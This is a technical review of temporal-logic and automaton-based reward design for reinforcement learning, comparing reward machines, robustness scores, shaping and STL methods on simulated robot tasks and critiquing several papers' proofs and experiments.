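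The researchers trained the policies in simulation with proximal policy optimisation, for 6 hours on cooking and 3 on serving. Each episode started in a random automaton state, so the arm could practise with the ketchup before it had learned to use the grill. The policies planned a path for the robot's hand rather than for the joints of its arm, which made them easier to run on the physical robots without further training.

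The researchers compared four versions of the method, each trained for the same amount of time: the automaton reward alone, with the safety controller, with general facts about the world, and with both. They tested each policy in 30 trials with the plates and the ketchup in random positions, and counted a trial as a success if the robustness of the whole task was positive.

The safety controller clearly raised the success rate. Without it, an episode ended at the first violation, so the robot had less time to explore and had to learn what to avoid. The controller prevented every safety violation during training, whereas a penalty for violations only made them less severe over time. Adding general facts also helped, more with serving than with cooking, because the cooking automaton is nearly a straight line and had few impossible branches to remove.

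Two imitation methods did much worse. Both learned from 200 demonstrations per robot, which the researchers recorded by steering the robots remotely in the simulator. Behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrated actions, failed at both tasks. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations, failed at cooking and occasionally succeeded at serving. According to Li and colleagues, its movements looked like the demonstrations but were not accurate enough to satisfy the predicates.

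The margins gave useful feedback at some stages but not others, because a guard gives a dense reward only if its predicates measure progress. For reaching and placing, the reward was a distance and improved as the hand got closer. For the grill switch, the reward changed only when the robot flipped it, and tests of the policy at separate automaton states showed that flipping the switch took longer to learn.

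The experiment shows that the combined method can handle a long task, but not how much the automaton helps beyond a robustness score alone, because no version learned from a robustness score for the whole episode. The group's earlier paper, *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, does not contain this comparison either, because it used no automaton. Its simulated car had to reach one goal in the first task and visit three in order in the second. The car learned from either the original robustness score for the whole episode or a smoothed version of it. The method with the smoothed score did about as well as the other on the first task and better on the second.

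### Cycles

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may work less well if the automaton has a cycle (a loop through two or more states). Suppose the robot on the line picks up a parcel at A and has to take it to C, but drops it if it lands between x = 3 and x = 5. Dropping the parcel sends the automaton from "A seen" back to "start". Since "start" is not a trap, the robot is rewarded for this transition as if it were progress. The transition's guard has a margin of 1 at x = 4, so a robot that goes back and forth between x = 1 and x = 4 gets a reward of 1 on every move and never delivers a parcel.

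They suggest potential-based rewards as a solution. These rewards are given for changes in a potential, so without discounting, they add up to zero around a loop.

### Paying for a shorter distance to the goal

In *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata*, Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues developed a potential-based reward that uses distances. A symbolic automaton has predicates on its transitions. In their version, a run succeeds if it reaches an accepting state, and extra states count the steps in tasks with deadlines.

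The basic reward is sparse. The agent receives a fixed amount when it first reaches an accepting state, usually the largest distance between any two states of the environment. If the line runs from 0 to 10, this is 10. On every move, the agent also receives

Φ(s, q) − Φ(s′, q′),

where Φ estimates how far it still has to travel. Φ is the distance to the nearest point that satisfies the next guard, plus the distances between the regions of the later guards. If the automaton offers several routes to acceptance, Φ uses the shortest.

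The distance between two regions here is the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point in either region is from the other region. For A (0 to 2) and C (8 to 10), it is 8. While the automaton is in "start", Φ is therefore the distance to A plus 8, and in "A seen" it is the distance to C. The extra rewards are:

| Trajectory | Φ at each position | Extra reward on each move | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
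| T1 | 11, 9, 7, 4, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 1 | 11 |
| T2 | 11, 9, 7, 4, 1, 0.5 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 0.5 | 10.5 |
| T3 | 11, 13, 15, 13, 11, 9 | −2, −2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| Waiting at 2.1 | 11, 9, 8.1, 8.1, 8.1, 8.1 | 2, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 2.9 |

T1 also receives 10 for completing the task, and waiting earns nothing. There is no longer a drop after A, because Φ already includes the trip to C while the robot is on its way to A.

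The Hausdorff distance can make Φ larger than the remaining distance, although the paper describes Φ as an underestimate. From x = 3, the robot needs to travel only 7 units, 1 to A and 6 more to C, but Φ is 9. The guarantee still holds, because shaping allows any potential.

The guarantee is that the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability. This holds for the sparse reward because returns are not discounted. Balakrishnan and colleagues use the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell to extend the result to the shaped reward. But the extension requires the potential to be zero at the end of every episode, and they set it to zero only in accepting states.

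This can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy succeeds half the time and otherwise finishes at x = 9 without having visited A, where Φ is 15. Another succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise finishes like T2. With the extra rewards as defined, the first has an expected return of 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (11 − 15) = 8.5, and the second has 0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 14.7, so the learner would choose the second policy even though it fails more often. Setting Φ to zero at the end of failed runs as well restores the guarantee. T2, T3 and the waiting run then all have a total of 11, so a near miss no longer earns more overall.

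Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the reward with tabular Q-learning on small grids, where 10% of moves went slightly off course. They compared it with the sparse reward and an older potential that depends only on the automaton state. On two of the four tasks, they also tested the window-based robustness rewards of Aksaray and colleagues. They trained each method five times.

In the simplest task, the agent had to reach a corner of a 6-by-6 grid within 15 steps. With the distance-based potential, it learned to succeed every time, sooner than with any other reward. The window-based rewards came second, but their results were unstable. The older potential was no better than the sparse reward, because the automaton did not change state until the agent arrived.

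The difference was larger on a 25-by-25 grid with three regions to visit in order. The agent learned nothing useful in 50,000 training rounds with either the sparse reward or the older potential, but it completed the task relatively quickly with the distance-based potential. The method of Aksaray and colleagues could not run because there were too many windows.

In another task, on a grid with walls, the agent could reach D either through A and B or through C. The route through C has fewer automaton transitions, but the walls made it much harder. The older potential favoured the route through C, and the agent rarely succeeded. The sparse reward did well because it treats both routes equally. The distance-based potential also did well, although it too does not account for walls. These results support using distances in the potential, but only for tabular learning on small grids. The researchers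 left guarantees for continuous environments to future work.

### Monitors with registers

An automaton can also store robustness values as it runs. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a version of LTLf in which every proposition has a value between 0 and 1. On the cart-pole task, for example, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as it tilts. "Not" turns a value v into 1 − v, and the other operators use minimums and maximums, as in robustness. These values have no sign, so 0.5 does not show whether the agent has met a goal.

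Their software translates a formula into a quantitative reward monitor, a state machine with registers that hold numbers. For "eventually a", a register holds the highest value of a so far, and for "always a", the lowest. At every step, the agent receives the current value of the whole formula, multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses. If the agent violates a formula that the software classifies as a safety rule, a fixed penalty replaces all its rewards for the rest of the run, so progress elsewhere cannot make up for the violation.

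The number of monitor states grows only linearly with the length of the formula, while the number of DFA states can grow doubly exponentially. The monitor can have fewer states because its registers hold most of the information. Its state changes in the same way whatever the agent does, so the state doesn't record whether the robot has been to A.

This undermines the paper's theorem that the agent needs to know only the environment state and the monitor state. At x = 7, both are the same before and after a visit to A, and only the registers differ. The agent would also have to observe the registers, which would make the state space much larger.

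The paper's worked example also reverses the order of events. For "a and eventually b", the printed rule combines the current value of a with the highest value of b so far, but the formula depends on b's values from that moment onwards. If we apply the rule to F(a and F c) with values of 0 and 1, T1 gets no reward, while the run 5, 7, 9, 6, 3, 1, which visits C before A, gets the full reward. None of the formulas in the experiments requires one event to follow another, so the tests could not have exposed either problem.

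Adalat and Belardinelli compared their quantitative monitors with Boolean ones and with hand-written rewards in 12 standard environments. They measured task completion with a score, averaged over training, that the agent never saw. The quantitative monitor scored higher than the Boolean one in 11 environments but lower than the hand-written reward in nine.

Not all of these comparisons isolate the effect of graded values. In several small grid environments, both monitors used true/false propositions. In others, the quantitative monitor had different formulas, often with an extra reward for something useful. Only on cart-pole, the pendulum and the two-legged walker did both monitors use the same formulas and weights while only one had graded values. The results for these three and two others are:

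| Environment | Hand-written reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor | Same formulas and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% | Yes |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% | Yes |
| Two-legged walker | 16.8% | 7.4% | 14.4% | Yes |
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% | No |
| Mountain car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% | No |

The largest gain was on the acrobot, a two-part pendulum that has to swing its tip up to a target height. But its quantitative monitor also rewarded upward speed and gave the goal five times as much weight, so the graded values may account for only part of the gain. On the ordinary pendulum, the Boolean version of "upright" was true only when the pendulum was exactly vertical, which almost never happens while it is moving. A small tolerance might have narrowed the gap between the Boolean and quantitative monitors.

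### Automata that change state gradually

An automaton changes state only when a guard becomes true, so a small change in one action usually has no effect on an automaton reward, and an algorithm cannot follow the reward's gradient. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) replaces the abrupt state changes with gradual ones.

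They turn each predicate's margin g into a probability,

1 / (1 + exp(−g)).

A margin of 0 gives 0.5, and larger margins give values closer to 1. A program uses these values to calculate a probability for every possible label, then uses the label probabilities to calculate a weight for every automaton state. The weights add up to 1, so the automaton can be partly in "A seen" and partly in "accepted". The rewards and discounts follow the scheme for infinite tasks that Bozkurt and others proposed in 2019, except that the reward is proportional to the total weight of the accepting states. The ε-moves become gradual in the same way.

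The method also works with reward machines, so we can apply it to the robot on the line. If we multiply all margins by 5 to make the changes sharper, the final weight of "accepted" is about 0.98 for T1, 0.08 for T2 and almost 0 for T3. If T2 ended at 7.6 instead of 7.5, its weight would rise to about 0.12. A differentiable simulator calculates how each action affects the robot's later positions, so the algorithm can work out how to change the actions to increase this weight.

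The signal almost disappears far from a guard's threshold. Moving from x = 4 to x = 4.1 raises the probability of "x > 8" by about one billionth, but it raises ordinary robustness by 0.1, the same as at any other distance. Bozkurt and colleagues found a similar effect in a parking example, where a car must brake hard enough to stop before the grass but not so hard that it stops short of the parking area. Changing the braking force barely changed the return except near the limits of the safe range. They argue that gradients from a simulator help because they are much less noisy than trial-and-error estimates, so the learner can follow them even when they are small.

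Bozkurt and colleagues also give a bound on how far the gradual return can be from the original one, which approaches the satisfaction probability in the limit. If every margin is large enough that the program reads each proposition correctly with probability p, there are n propositions, and β is the discount in accepting states, the difference is supposed to be less than

1 / (1 + (1 − β) / (1 − p)ⁿ).

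The proof considers only the case in which all n propositions are wrong at once. A single wrong proposition is much more likely and can be enough to change the automaton state. For p = 0.99, β = 0.99 and two propositions, the bound is about 0.01. If one wrong proposition is enough, the same calculation gives 0.5. The two versions still get closer as the probabilities become sharper, but the formula can greatly understate the difference.

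The experiments used a cart with a pole and three simulated legged robots: a hopper, a cheetah and a four-legged ant. The legged robots had to stay above a minimum height, keep returning to a safer height, and speed up and then stop. Two algorithms that use simulator gradients, SHAC and AHAC, learned from the gradual reward. The researchers compared them with proximal policy optimisation and soft actor-critic, which do not use such gradients, over 100 million steps with five training runs each.

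The gradient-based algorithms learned near-optimal policies in all four environments. On the cart and the hopper, they reached returns above 0.8 within 20 million steps. Proximal policy optimisation needed all 100 million steps on the hopper and learned worse policies on the cheetah and the ant. Soft actor-critic never received a meaningful reward on the cart. The automaton for that task has three states with 64 transitions each, and only one of these transitions gives any reward.

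Further tests showed that the improvement depended on both the gradual reward and the simulator's gradients. With the ordinary automaton reward, SHAC and AHAC mostly did worse than the other two algorithms and learned no reasonable policy for the cheetah or the ant. The other two algorithms did no better with the gradual reward than with the ordinary one. All the algorithms learned optimal policies for much simpler formulas, such as "eventually exceed this speed", so the main difficulty came from the formulas rather than the robots. The method needs a differentiable simulator and does not extend directly to environments with discrete states. The designer also has to tune how sharply the probabilities change.

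Bozkurt and colleagues also made the two HalfCheetah reward machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues differentiable. After three million steps, SHAC had a return of about 15,400 on the first task, compared with 8,300 for counterfactual experience, and about 21,100 on the second, compared with 9,100 for sub-policies with shaping. They took the older results from a published graph instead of rerunning those methods. Since SHAC needs a differentiable simulator, the two sets of experiments may have used different physics, which could explain some of the gap.

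## Reward machines for signal temporal logic

Li and colleagues considered STL for their 2019 automaton reward but chose TLTL. Their reasons were that STL "does not have an automaton counterpart" and that a reward defined on it is both non-Markovian and sparse. In 2025, Meng and colleagues still described STL as lacking an automaton representation.

Researchers who verify software had long used automata that measure time, and had translated metric interval temporal logic (MITL) into them. MITL resembles STL but uses propositions instead of predicates, and its time intervals must be longer than a single instant. According to *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026), STL had also been translated, but into machines that read a continuous signal, while a learning agent receives one observation at a time. By the end of 2025, *About Time* had added clocks to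 reward machines. Bozkurt and colleagues went further by deriving the machine from an STL formula, in a form that standard learning algorithms can use.

### Clocks and copies

An ordinary automaton records which events have happened, but not how long ago. A timed automaton adds clocks, which are numbers that grow as time passes. A transition can reset a clock to zero or require its value to be within certain limits. One clock is enough for "whenever the robot visits A, it reaches C within 3 minutes". It only has to time the first visit to A since the robot last reached C, because reaching C satisfies the requirement for every visit so far.

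Other formulas need more clocks. *On MITL and alternating timed automata over infinite words* (Brihaye, Estiévenart and Geeraerts, 2014) gives the example "after every p, there is a q between 2 and 3 time units later". If p occurs at times 0 and 0.5, a q at time 2.1 falls within the interval for the first p but is too early for the second. The automaton therefore has to time each p separately, and the number of clocks depends on how often p occurs.

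A one-clock alternating timed automaton handles this by copying itself. Each copy has its own clock and location, the usual term for a state of a timed automaton. At an "or", at least one branch has to accept, while at an "and", the automaton starts a copy for each branch and all the copies have to accept. In the example, every p leaves one copy checking for the next p and starts another, with its clock at zero, that waits for a q.

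Bozkurt and colleagues turn each "or" into an extra action, so the agent chooses the branch, as it does with the ε-moves of limit-deterministic automata. For "and", their program keeps a memory list with one entry per clock value. The agent observes this list along with the environment's state, which makes the reward Markovian. The time between two observations may vary, because STL deadlines are set in real time, not steps.

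### Sharing weight between locations

Each entry in the memory list also has a weight for every location, and all the weights in the list add up to 1. When an "and" creates copies, they share the original's weight equally. Margins also move weight because, as in the earlier differentiable rewards for LTL, a predicate with a margin near zero counts as partly true and partly false, as if the robot's sensors were noisy.

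The paper's worked example has a target region from x = 3 to x = 5, so the margin is 1 − |x − 4|. From some moment on, whenever the robot is outside the region, it must be back within 1 time unit:

F G (outside implies F[0,1] inside).

The automaton has five locations:

| Location | Meaning | Accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The agent has not yet committed to staying near the region | No |
| Committed | The automaton watches for departures | Yes |
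| Timer on | The robot has left and has 1 time unit to return | No |
| Returned | The robot came back in time | Yes |
| Late | The time ran out | No |

The robot counts as inside with probability 0.5 plus the margin, cut off at 0 and 1. The reward on each step is r times the total weight in accepting locations, with r = 0.1. These are the first two steps:

| Position | Time since last observation | Agent's choice | Memory list afterwards | Reward |
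|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.7 | Commit | Clock 1.1: weight 1 in "committed" | 0.1 |
| 3.1 | 0.6 | None | Clock 1.7: weight 0.8 in "committed". Clock 0: weight 0.2 in "timer on" | 0.08 |

On the first step, the agent commits, and all the weight moves from "waiting" to "committed". The robot is well outside the region, but this transition does not depend on its position. The clock reads 1.1 after an interval of 0.7, so it must have read 0.4 before the interval.

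On the second step, the robot is inside the region by 0.1 and counts as inside with probability 0.6, so 0.6 of the weight stays in "committed". The other 0.4 goes to an "and", which splits it in half. One 0.2 share returns to "committed" so that later departures are still detected, which brings the weight there to 0.8. The other 0.2 starts a new entry in "timer on", with its clock at zero. Only "committed" is accepting, so the reward falls to 0.08.

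At the next step, the robot is at x = 5, exactly on the boundary, so half of the timer's weight counts as having returned. One step later, the robot is well inside the region at x = 3.8, but the other half is still in "timer on" when its clock reaches 1.2, so it moves to "late". This weight of 0.1 can never leave "late", so no later reward can exceed 0.09.

### What a high return guarantees

The rewards and discounts follow the 2019 scheme for Büchi automata, in which accepting states give a reward of r and have a stronger discount than other states. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

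Few tasks can meet this condition, because a return of 1 requires all the weight to be in accepting locations at every step. The robot on the line must visit A and then C. Its automaton starts in a non-accepting location, and the robot needs several steps to finish, so its return is below 1 for every fixed r. The guarantee can apply to a rule such as "x is always below 10", whose automaton starts in an accepting location.

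For lower returns, the paper describes the expected return as a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. It is not known whether every STL formula has an automaton for which the two are equal. The lower bound fails, however, when the program averages over copies. Suppose the robot in the example commits while it is inside the region, goes outside for one observation and returns in time. With exact yes/no predicates, half of the weight then stays in "returned" permanently. If the robot later leaves forever, it violates the formula but still earns at least half of the full reward on every subsequent step, however small r is.

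More excursions make this worse, because each one halves the weight left in "committed". After ten short excursions, this weight is 1/1024, so leaving forever reduces the robot's reward by less than 0.1%. The automaton accepts only if every copy accepts, whereas the average lets successful copies make up for failed ones and gives later copies less influence.

The memory list can also grow without limit, so Bozkurt and colleagues cap it at N entries. When the list is full, the program discards each new entry and treats its weight as rejected. This is conservative, but a policy that satisfies the formula can lose reward because the list is too short.

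Brihaye and colleagues describe a way to store fewer clock values. If three copies in the same location have clocks at 0.42, 1.2 and 5.7, the program can store the interval from 0.42 to 5.7 instead of all three values. For every MITL formula, the clocks can be grouped so that the number of intervals stays below a constant and the automaton still accepts the same traces. Bozkurt and colleagues suggest using intervals in future work. This result would not cover all of STL, because an STL formula may require something at one exact instant, which MITL excludes.

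### Scoring a run before it ends

The learners that Bozkurt and colleagues used for comparison received a robustness score at every step, so a program had to score unfinished runs. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) had introduced robustness intervals for this purpose in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*. The lower end of the interval is the lowest score any continuation of the run could produce, and the upper end is the highest. The run is certain to satisfy the formula if the lower end is positive, and certain to violate it if the upper end is negative.

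Take the robot on the line with its full task, F(a and F c) and G s. Suppose the line runs from 0 to 10 and the next positions could be anywhere on it. The intervals are:

| Positions seen | T1 (5, 3, 1, 4, 7, 9) | T2 (5, 3, 1, 4, 7, 7.5) | T3 (5, 7, 9, 7, 5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1, 2, 3 or 4 | −3 to 1 | −3 to 1 | −3 to 1 |
| First 5 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −3 |
| All 6 | 1 | −0.5 | −3 |

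T3's failure is certain one step before the end, because a single position cannot be in both A and C. Deshmukh and colleagues used such early verdicts to stop simulations of car components. In most of their experiments, this saved 10% to 20% of the simulation time and added less than 1% in computation.

They also proved that some formulas without deadlines need only constant memory. For "a, and then c", a program can keep the best margin of a so far, M, and the best score for the whole sequence so far, R. When a new position arrives with margins p for a and q for c, the updates are

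M ← max(M, p), then R ← max(R, min(q, M)).

On T1, R is −3 for the first four positions, then −1, then 1. It does not change when the robot reaches A, because the starting position already scored −3 and the robot is still far from C.

An interval can only shrink, so it is a poor guide to what is happening now. Zhang, An and colleagues (2023), in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example of a car whose speed must stay below 10 for 100 time units. It exceeds the limit from time 20 to time 35, by at most 5, and again from 40 to 45. The upper end of the interval drops to −5 at time 30 and stays there, so it doesn't show the car's recovery or its second violation. Zhang and colleagues propose a monitor that measures how close the current moment is to causing a violation.

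### Five environments and two formulas

Bozkurt and colleagues tested their reward machine in five simulated environments: a cart with a pole, the robot arms Reacher and Pusher, the robot Fetch and the robotic hand Adroit. The formulas in each environment used one variable, x, the horizontal position of the cart, fingertip or hand. The researchers shifted and rescaled x so that it started near 0.

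The partial formula required x to go above 3 and later below −3, and always to stay between −6 and 6. The full formula also required x to be between −2 and 2 within 30 steps after every visit to either target region. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps and ended early only if the agent broke the safety rule. The experiments did not use the environments' own rewards, so the agent did not have to keep the pole upright in the cart-pole task.

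All the agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), but they differed in memory and reward:

| Agent | Memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Automaton states and a list of up to 50 entries | Weight in accepting locations, with gradual transitions |
| Discrete reward machine | The same | The same, but with exact yes/no predicates |
| Stacked history | The last 5, 50 or 500 values of x | Online robustness |
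| Recurrent policy | A network that learns what to remember | Online robustness |

The deadline needed a timed automaton, but ordinary Büchi automata were enough for the rest of the formula. Each agent trained for 400,000 steps with five random seeds, and the researchers tested it on 100 episodes every 5,000 steps.

On the partial formula, both reward-machine agents soon satisfied the task every time. They had higher success rates than the other agents in every environment except Fetch, where the others were competitive. On the full formula, the history-based agents' success rates dropped sharply, while both reward-machine agents reached optimal or nearly optimal rates. In Fetch, the reward-machine agents did better on the full formula than on the partial one, possibly because the requirement to return to the centre gave them useful feedback.

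The paper presents these results as learning curves, without a table of final numbers. The researchers smoothed the curves by taking the maximum over nearby tests and then averaging, which raises every curve, especially the unstable ones. They also counted negative robustness scores as zero, so the averages do not show how badly the failed runs went.

### Memory, reward or both

The reward machine changes both the agent's memory and its reward, so the main comparison cannot show which of them helped. A test on the partial formula could have isolated the reward better by adding M, R and the lowest safety margin so far to the state of an agent rewarded with robustness. That agent would have had all the memory it needed, so any remaining gap would have come from the reward.

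The rewards also differ in sign, which may matter a great deal when an episode can end early. If the online score treats the run so far as complete, an agent that starts at x = 0 receives −3 per step. The score stays at −3 until the agent has reached the first target and moved back below x = 0 on its way to the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays between x = 0 and the first target collects about −298 over 500 steps. An agent that runs past the upper safety limit after 20 steps ends the episode with about −55. An agent that has not yet learned to head for the second target would do better by crossing the safety limit. The reward machine never gives negative rewards, so its agent cannot gain by ending an episode early.

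The discrete reward machine has the same memory as the gradual version, so comparing the two isolates the effect of margins better. Its success rates were generally close to the gradual version's, but its robustness scores were usually lower. Yes/no transitions were therefore enough for the agent to learn the task, and using margins mainly increased its robustness.

The size of the effect on margins probably depends on how the researchers set the transitions. In the experiments, a position counts fully as reaching an accepting state only when it is at least 1 unit past the threshold, and it starts to count as a violation 1 unit before the limit. An agent that collects the full reward therefore keeps margins of about 1 or more, and the highest possible robustness is 1.5. These settings can also punish safe behaviour. An agent that stays at x = 5.1 never breaks the rule, but it loses a tenth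 of its remaining weight on every step, which adds up to about 90% of the original weight after 22 steps.

The list of 50 entries is not much smaller than the longest history. With five locations, as in the worked example, it would hold 300 numbers, compared with 500 in the longest stack. Its contents are more useful, though, because each clock directly measures the time since a visit. For this deadline, a single clock would have been enough, since returning to the centre meets the deadline for every earlier visit.

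Bozkurt and colleagues compared their method only with general-purpose forms of memory, arguing that no existing learning method for STL supports arbitrarily nested formulas. Meng and colleagues' method excludes "always eventually", so it cannot express the full formula, but it could have provided a more demanding comparison on the partial formula.

The experiments also depart from the theory by using PPO's default discount factor of 0.99 in every state instead of the two factors that the guarantee relies on, so the guarantee does not cover the trained policies. The paper defines the robustness of "and" as the maximum of its two parts' robustness values instead of the minimum. This is probably a misprint, since the rewards for the history-based agents came from an existing tool, RTAMT.

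### STL formulas as events

In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) have a designer write the reward machine by hand and use STL only for the events that move it from one state to another. They chose this because translating a whole formula tends to produce a large automaton that obscures the task.

An ordinary reward machine reads propositions about the latest step. Here, a proposition can also be a condition on a robustness interval, such as "the lower end is at least β" or "the upper end is at most β". A driving task, for example, can have an event for "the car has been too close to the one in front for the last 10 steps". An ordinary reward machine would need extra states to count those steps. Several machines can run at the same time, and the agent receives a weighted sum of their rewards.

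The agent observes the state of the environment and of each machine, and can also observe the robustness of the event formulas. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues recommend short formulas evaluated over a sliding window, because the score of a long formula provides little information until the episode is nearly over. The window also avoids the problem that Zhang and colleagues describe, because old violations drop out of it.

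These observations do not always make the reward Markovian. Suppose the agent receives a penalty when a car has been out of the right lane for 10 steps in a row. The robustness of this event depends on the car's best position within the 10-step window, but not on when the car was there. Two cars can have the same score and the same current position although one is about to incur the penalty and the other has several steps left. A clock would distinguish them. No theorem connects the return to a formula for the whole task, so the designer has to choose rewards that lead to the right behaviour.

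### A key, a cart and a motorway

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, also with PPO. In the first, an agent on a grid had to pick up a key and open a door. The machine had three states: no key, key, and door open. The researchers compared it with an agent that received only the environment's own reward, which is close to 1 for a quick success and 0 for a failure. They trained each agent five times on each grid size:

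| Grid | Average reward with the machine | Average reward without it | Runs without it that learned the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 0.949 | 0.176 | 1 of 5 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.972 | 0.972 | 5 of 5 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.963 | 0.767 | 4 of 5 |
| 9 × 9 | 0.977 | 0.782 | 4 of 5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.972 | 0.775 | 4 of 5 |
| 11 × 11 | 0.978 | 0.393 | 2 of 5 |
| 12 × 12 | 0.979 | 0.197 | 1 of 5 |

The last column follows from the paper's averages and standard deviations, which are consistent with each run either succeeding almost fully or earning no reward. With the reward machine, every run learned the task. On the largest grid, the average episode took 27 steps with the machine and 926 without it. The poor result on the smallest grid suggests that five runs are too few to show how the gap depends on grid size.

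STL contributes little to this task. The task's two events are "has had the key" and "has had the key and opens the door", which an ordinary reward machine can track with plain propositions. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of a reward machine, but not of adding STL to one.

The cart-pole task makes better use of the logic. The cart had to visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there, while keeping the pole upright for 500 steps. The agent earned 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A and 10 per step in B. This reward has a trap, since an agent that has reached A can keep earning 2 per step without ever looking for B. The researchers added a second machine that ends the episode when this formula becomes true:

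F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0).

It describes a cart that stays on the left for 300 steps, starting at some point between steps 100 and 200. In ten training runs without this machine, some policies levelled off at a total reward of about 800. With it, all ten reached about 3,000, which means they completed the task.

This change is large given how small the penalty is. The formula cannot become true before step 400, so a stuck agent loses at most the reward for the last 100 steps, which is 200 points. The paper does not report how many of the ten runs got stuck without the second machine. If only two or three did, chance could explain part of the difference.

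The third task was to drive on a motorway quickly and without collisions, preferably in the right lane. The events covered being too close to a car in front, driving at a speed of 25 or less for a whole window, and staying out of the right lane for a whole window. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues also wrote longer formulas to evaluate the trained agents. One required the car to stay in the right lane for 15 steps at some point in the episode.

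They trained agents with several settings of the rewards and penalties and tested each on 100 episodes after every 100,000 steps. Performance improved under every setting, and agents with a lower reward for staying out of the right lane satisfied the right-lane formula more often. A designer can therefore adjust the driving style by changing individual rewards. They did not train an agent on the environment's original reward, so it is unclear whether the reward machine improved the driving overall.

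## How readable the two kinds of reward are

Researchers often recommend temporal logic rewards on the grounds that people can read them. In their 2019 paper on the hot-dog robots, Li and colleagues describe an interpretable reward as one that a person can easily understand and knows how to improve. But a person may want to read several different things:

- the formula, to see what task it describes;
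- the structure of the reward, to see which events or distances earn how much;
- a single reward, to see why a particular run earned it;
- the trained policy, to see which parts of the task it can do.

Automaton rewards and robustness scores can both start from the same temporal logic formula, so they differ mainly in how easily a person can read the rest of the reward.

### One failed run, read both ways

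The robot on the line has to satisfy F(a and F c) and G s. As an automaton reward, this becomes four states and one payment, a reward of 1 for entering "accepted". As a robustness score, it becomes

min[ max over t of min(2 − x(t), max over t′ ≥ t of (x(t′) − 8)), min over t of (10 − x(t)) ].

Each term has a meaning, but a reader has to work outwards from the innermost bracket. Experts make mistakes with such expressions too. The printed versions of the toast reward, the STL flag updates and the 2026 STL reward machine each have a maximum that should be a minimum, or the reverse.

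On T2 (5, 3, 1, 4, 7, 7.5), the automaton reward is 0 and the automaton finishes in "A seen". A person can tell at once that the robot has been to A and still needs C, but not that it stopped half a unit short. The robustness score of −0.5 gives the distance but not the part of the task that it belongs to. To find that out, a person has to trace the minimums and maximums back:

1. The score is the smaller of −0.5 for the two visits and 2.5 for the safety rule.
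2. The −0.5 for the visits comes from x = 1, where a has a margin of 1 and "F c" has −0.5.
3. The −0.5 for "F c" comes from the last position, x = 7.5, which is 0.5 short of C.

Tracing does not always produce a useful explanation. T3 (5, 7, 9, 7, 5, 3) scores −3, which can be traced equally validly to the starting position, 3 units from A, or to the fifth position, 3 units from both A and C. Neither trace shows that the robot visited C too early or that it finished one unit from A. The automaton doesn't show this either, since it stays in "start" throughout.

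A reward that combines the two gives both kinds of information. If the reward is the margin of the automaton's next guard, the robot's last move on T2 gets a reward of −0.5 in the state "A seen". A reader can tell from the state which region is missing and from the reward how far the robot is from it.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues also argue that the states of a reward machine let a person trace why the agent received a reward. This is easiest with one machine and one reward. When several machines run in parallel, as their framework allows, the person first has to separate the weighted sum into its parts. Shaping makes tracing harder still because it can add rewards unrelated to the task. With the potential used earlier, T2 receives −1 at the end of the episode only because the potential has to return to zero.

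### Testing a policy one stage at a time

The best evidence that an automaton helps people understand a policy comes from the hot-dog experiment. The policy received the automaton state as an input, so Li and colleagues could start it at any stage of the task. At regular intervals during training, they started the latest policy in each automaton state and ran it 30 times with the plates and ketchup in random places. Each run lasted 100 steps for the serving robot and 200 for the cooking robot. They recorded how often the robot completed the stage and how many steps it took.

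The results showed which stages were slow to learn and suggested why:

| Stage | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a position | Easiest for the cooking robot | The reward is a distance |
| Picking up and placing | Next easiest | Reaching, combined with opening and closing the gripper |
| Turning the grill on or off | Slow at first, then quick to improve | The reward changes only when the switch flips, but the switch is always in the same place |
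| Applying ketchup | Took the most steps, with a lower final success rate | Many substeps and large changes in the hand's position and angle |

For the serving robot's first stage, which is only waiting, the researchers instead measured how often the robot's effort stayed below a threshold.

A single success rate for the whole task would not have shown that the problem was at the grill switch. Li and colleagues suggest that a designer could then start more training episodes at the difficult stage. However, with 30 runs, a measured success rate of 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences between stages may be due to chance. A robot may also complete every stage separately but fail the whole task because one stage leaves it in an awkward position for the next.

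A robustness score has no stages from which to start a policy. A designer can still record the score of each part of the formula over many runs to see which part usually fails. These scores do not show whether the robot could have completed a later part if it had reached it.

One can also ignore the reward and look for a formula that describes what the policy does. Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, train a new policy for each candidate formula and compare its choice of actions with that of the policy they want to explain. The search moves to a neighbouring formula whenever that gives a closer match, and stops when none does. They tested the method on simulated capture the flag, car parking and robot navigation.

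Every candidate formula has the form "eventually this, and always that", with no temporal operators inside either part. This keeps the explanations short but excludes "first A, then C", so the search could not return the right formula even for a robot that had learned the task on the line perfectly.

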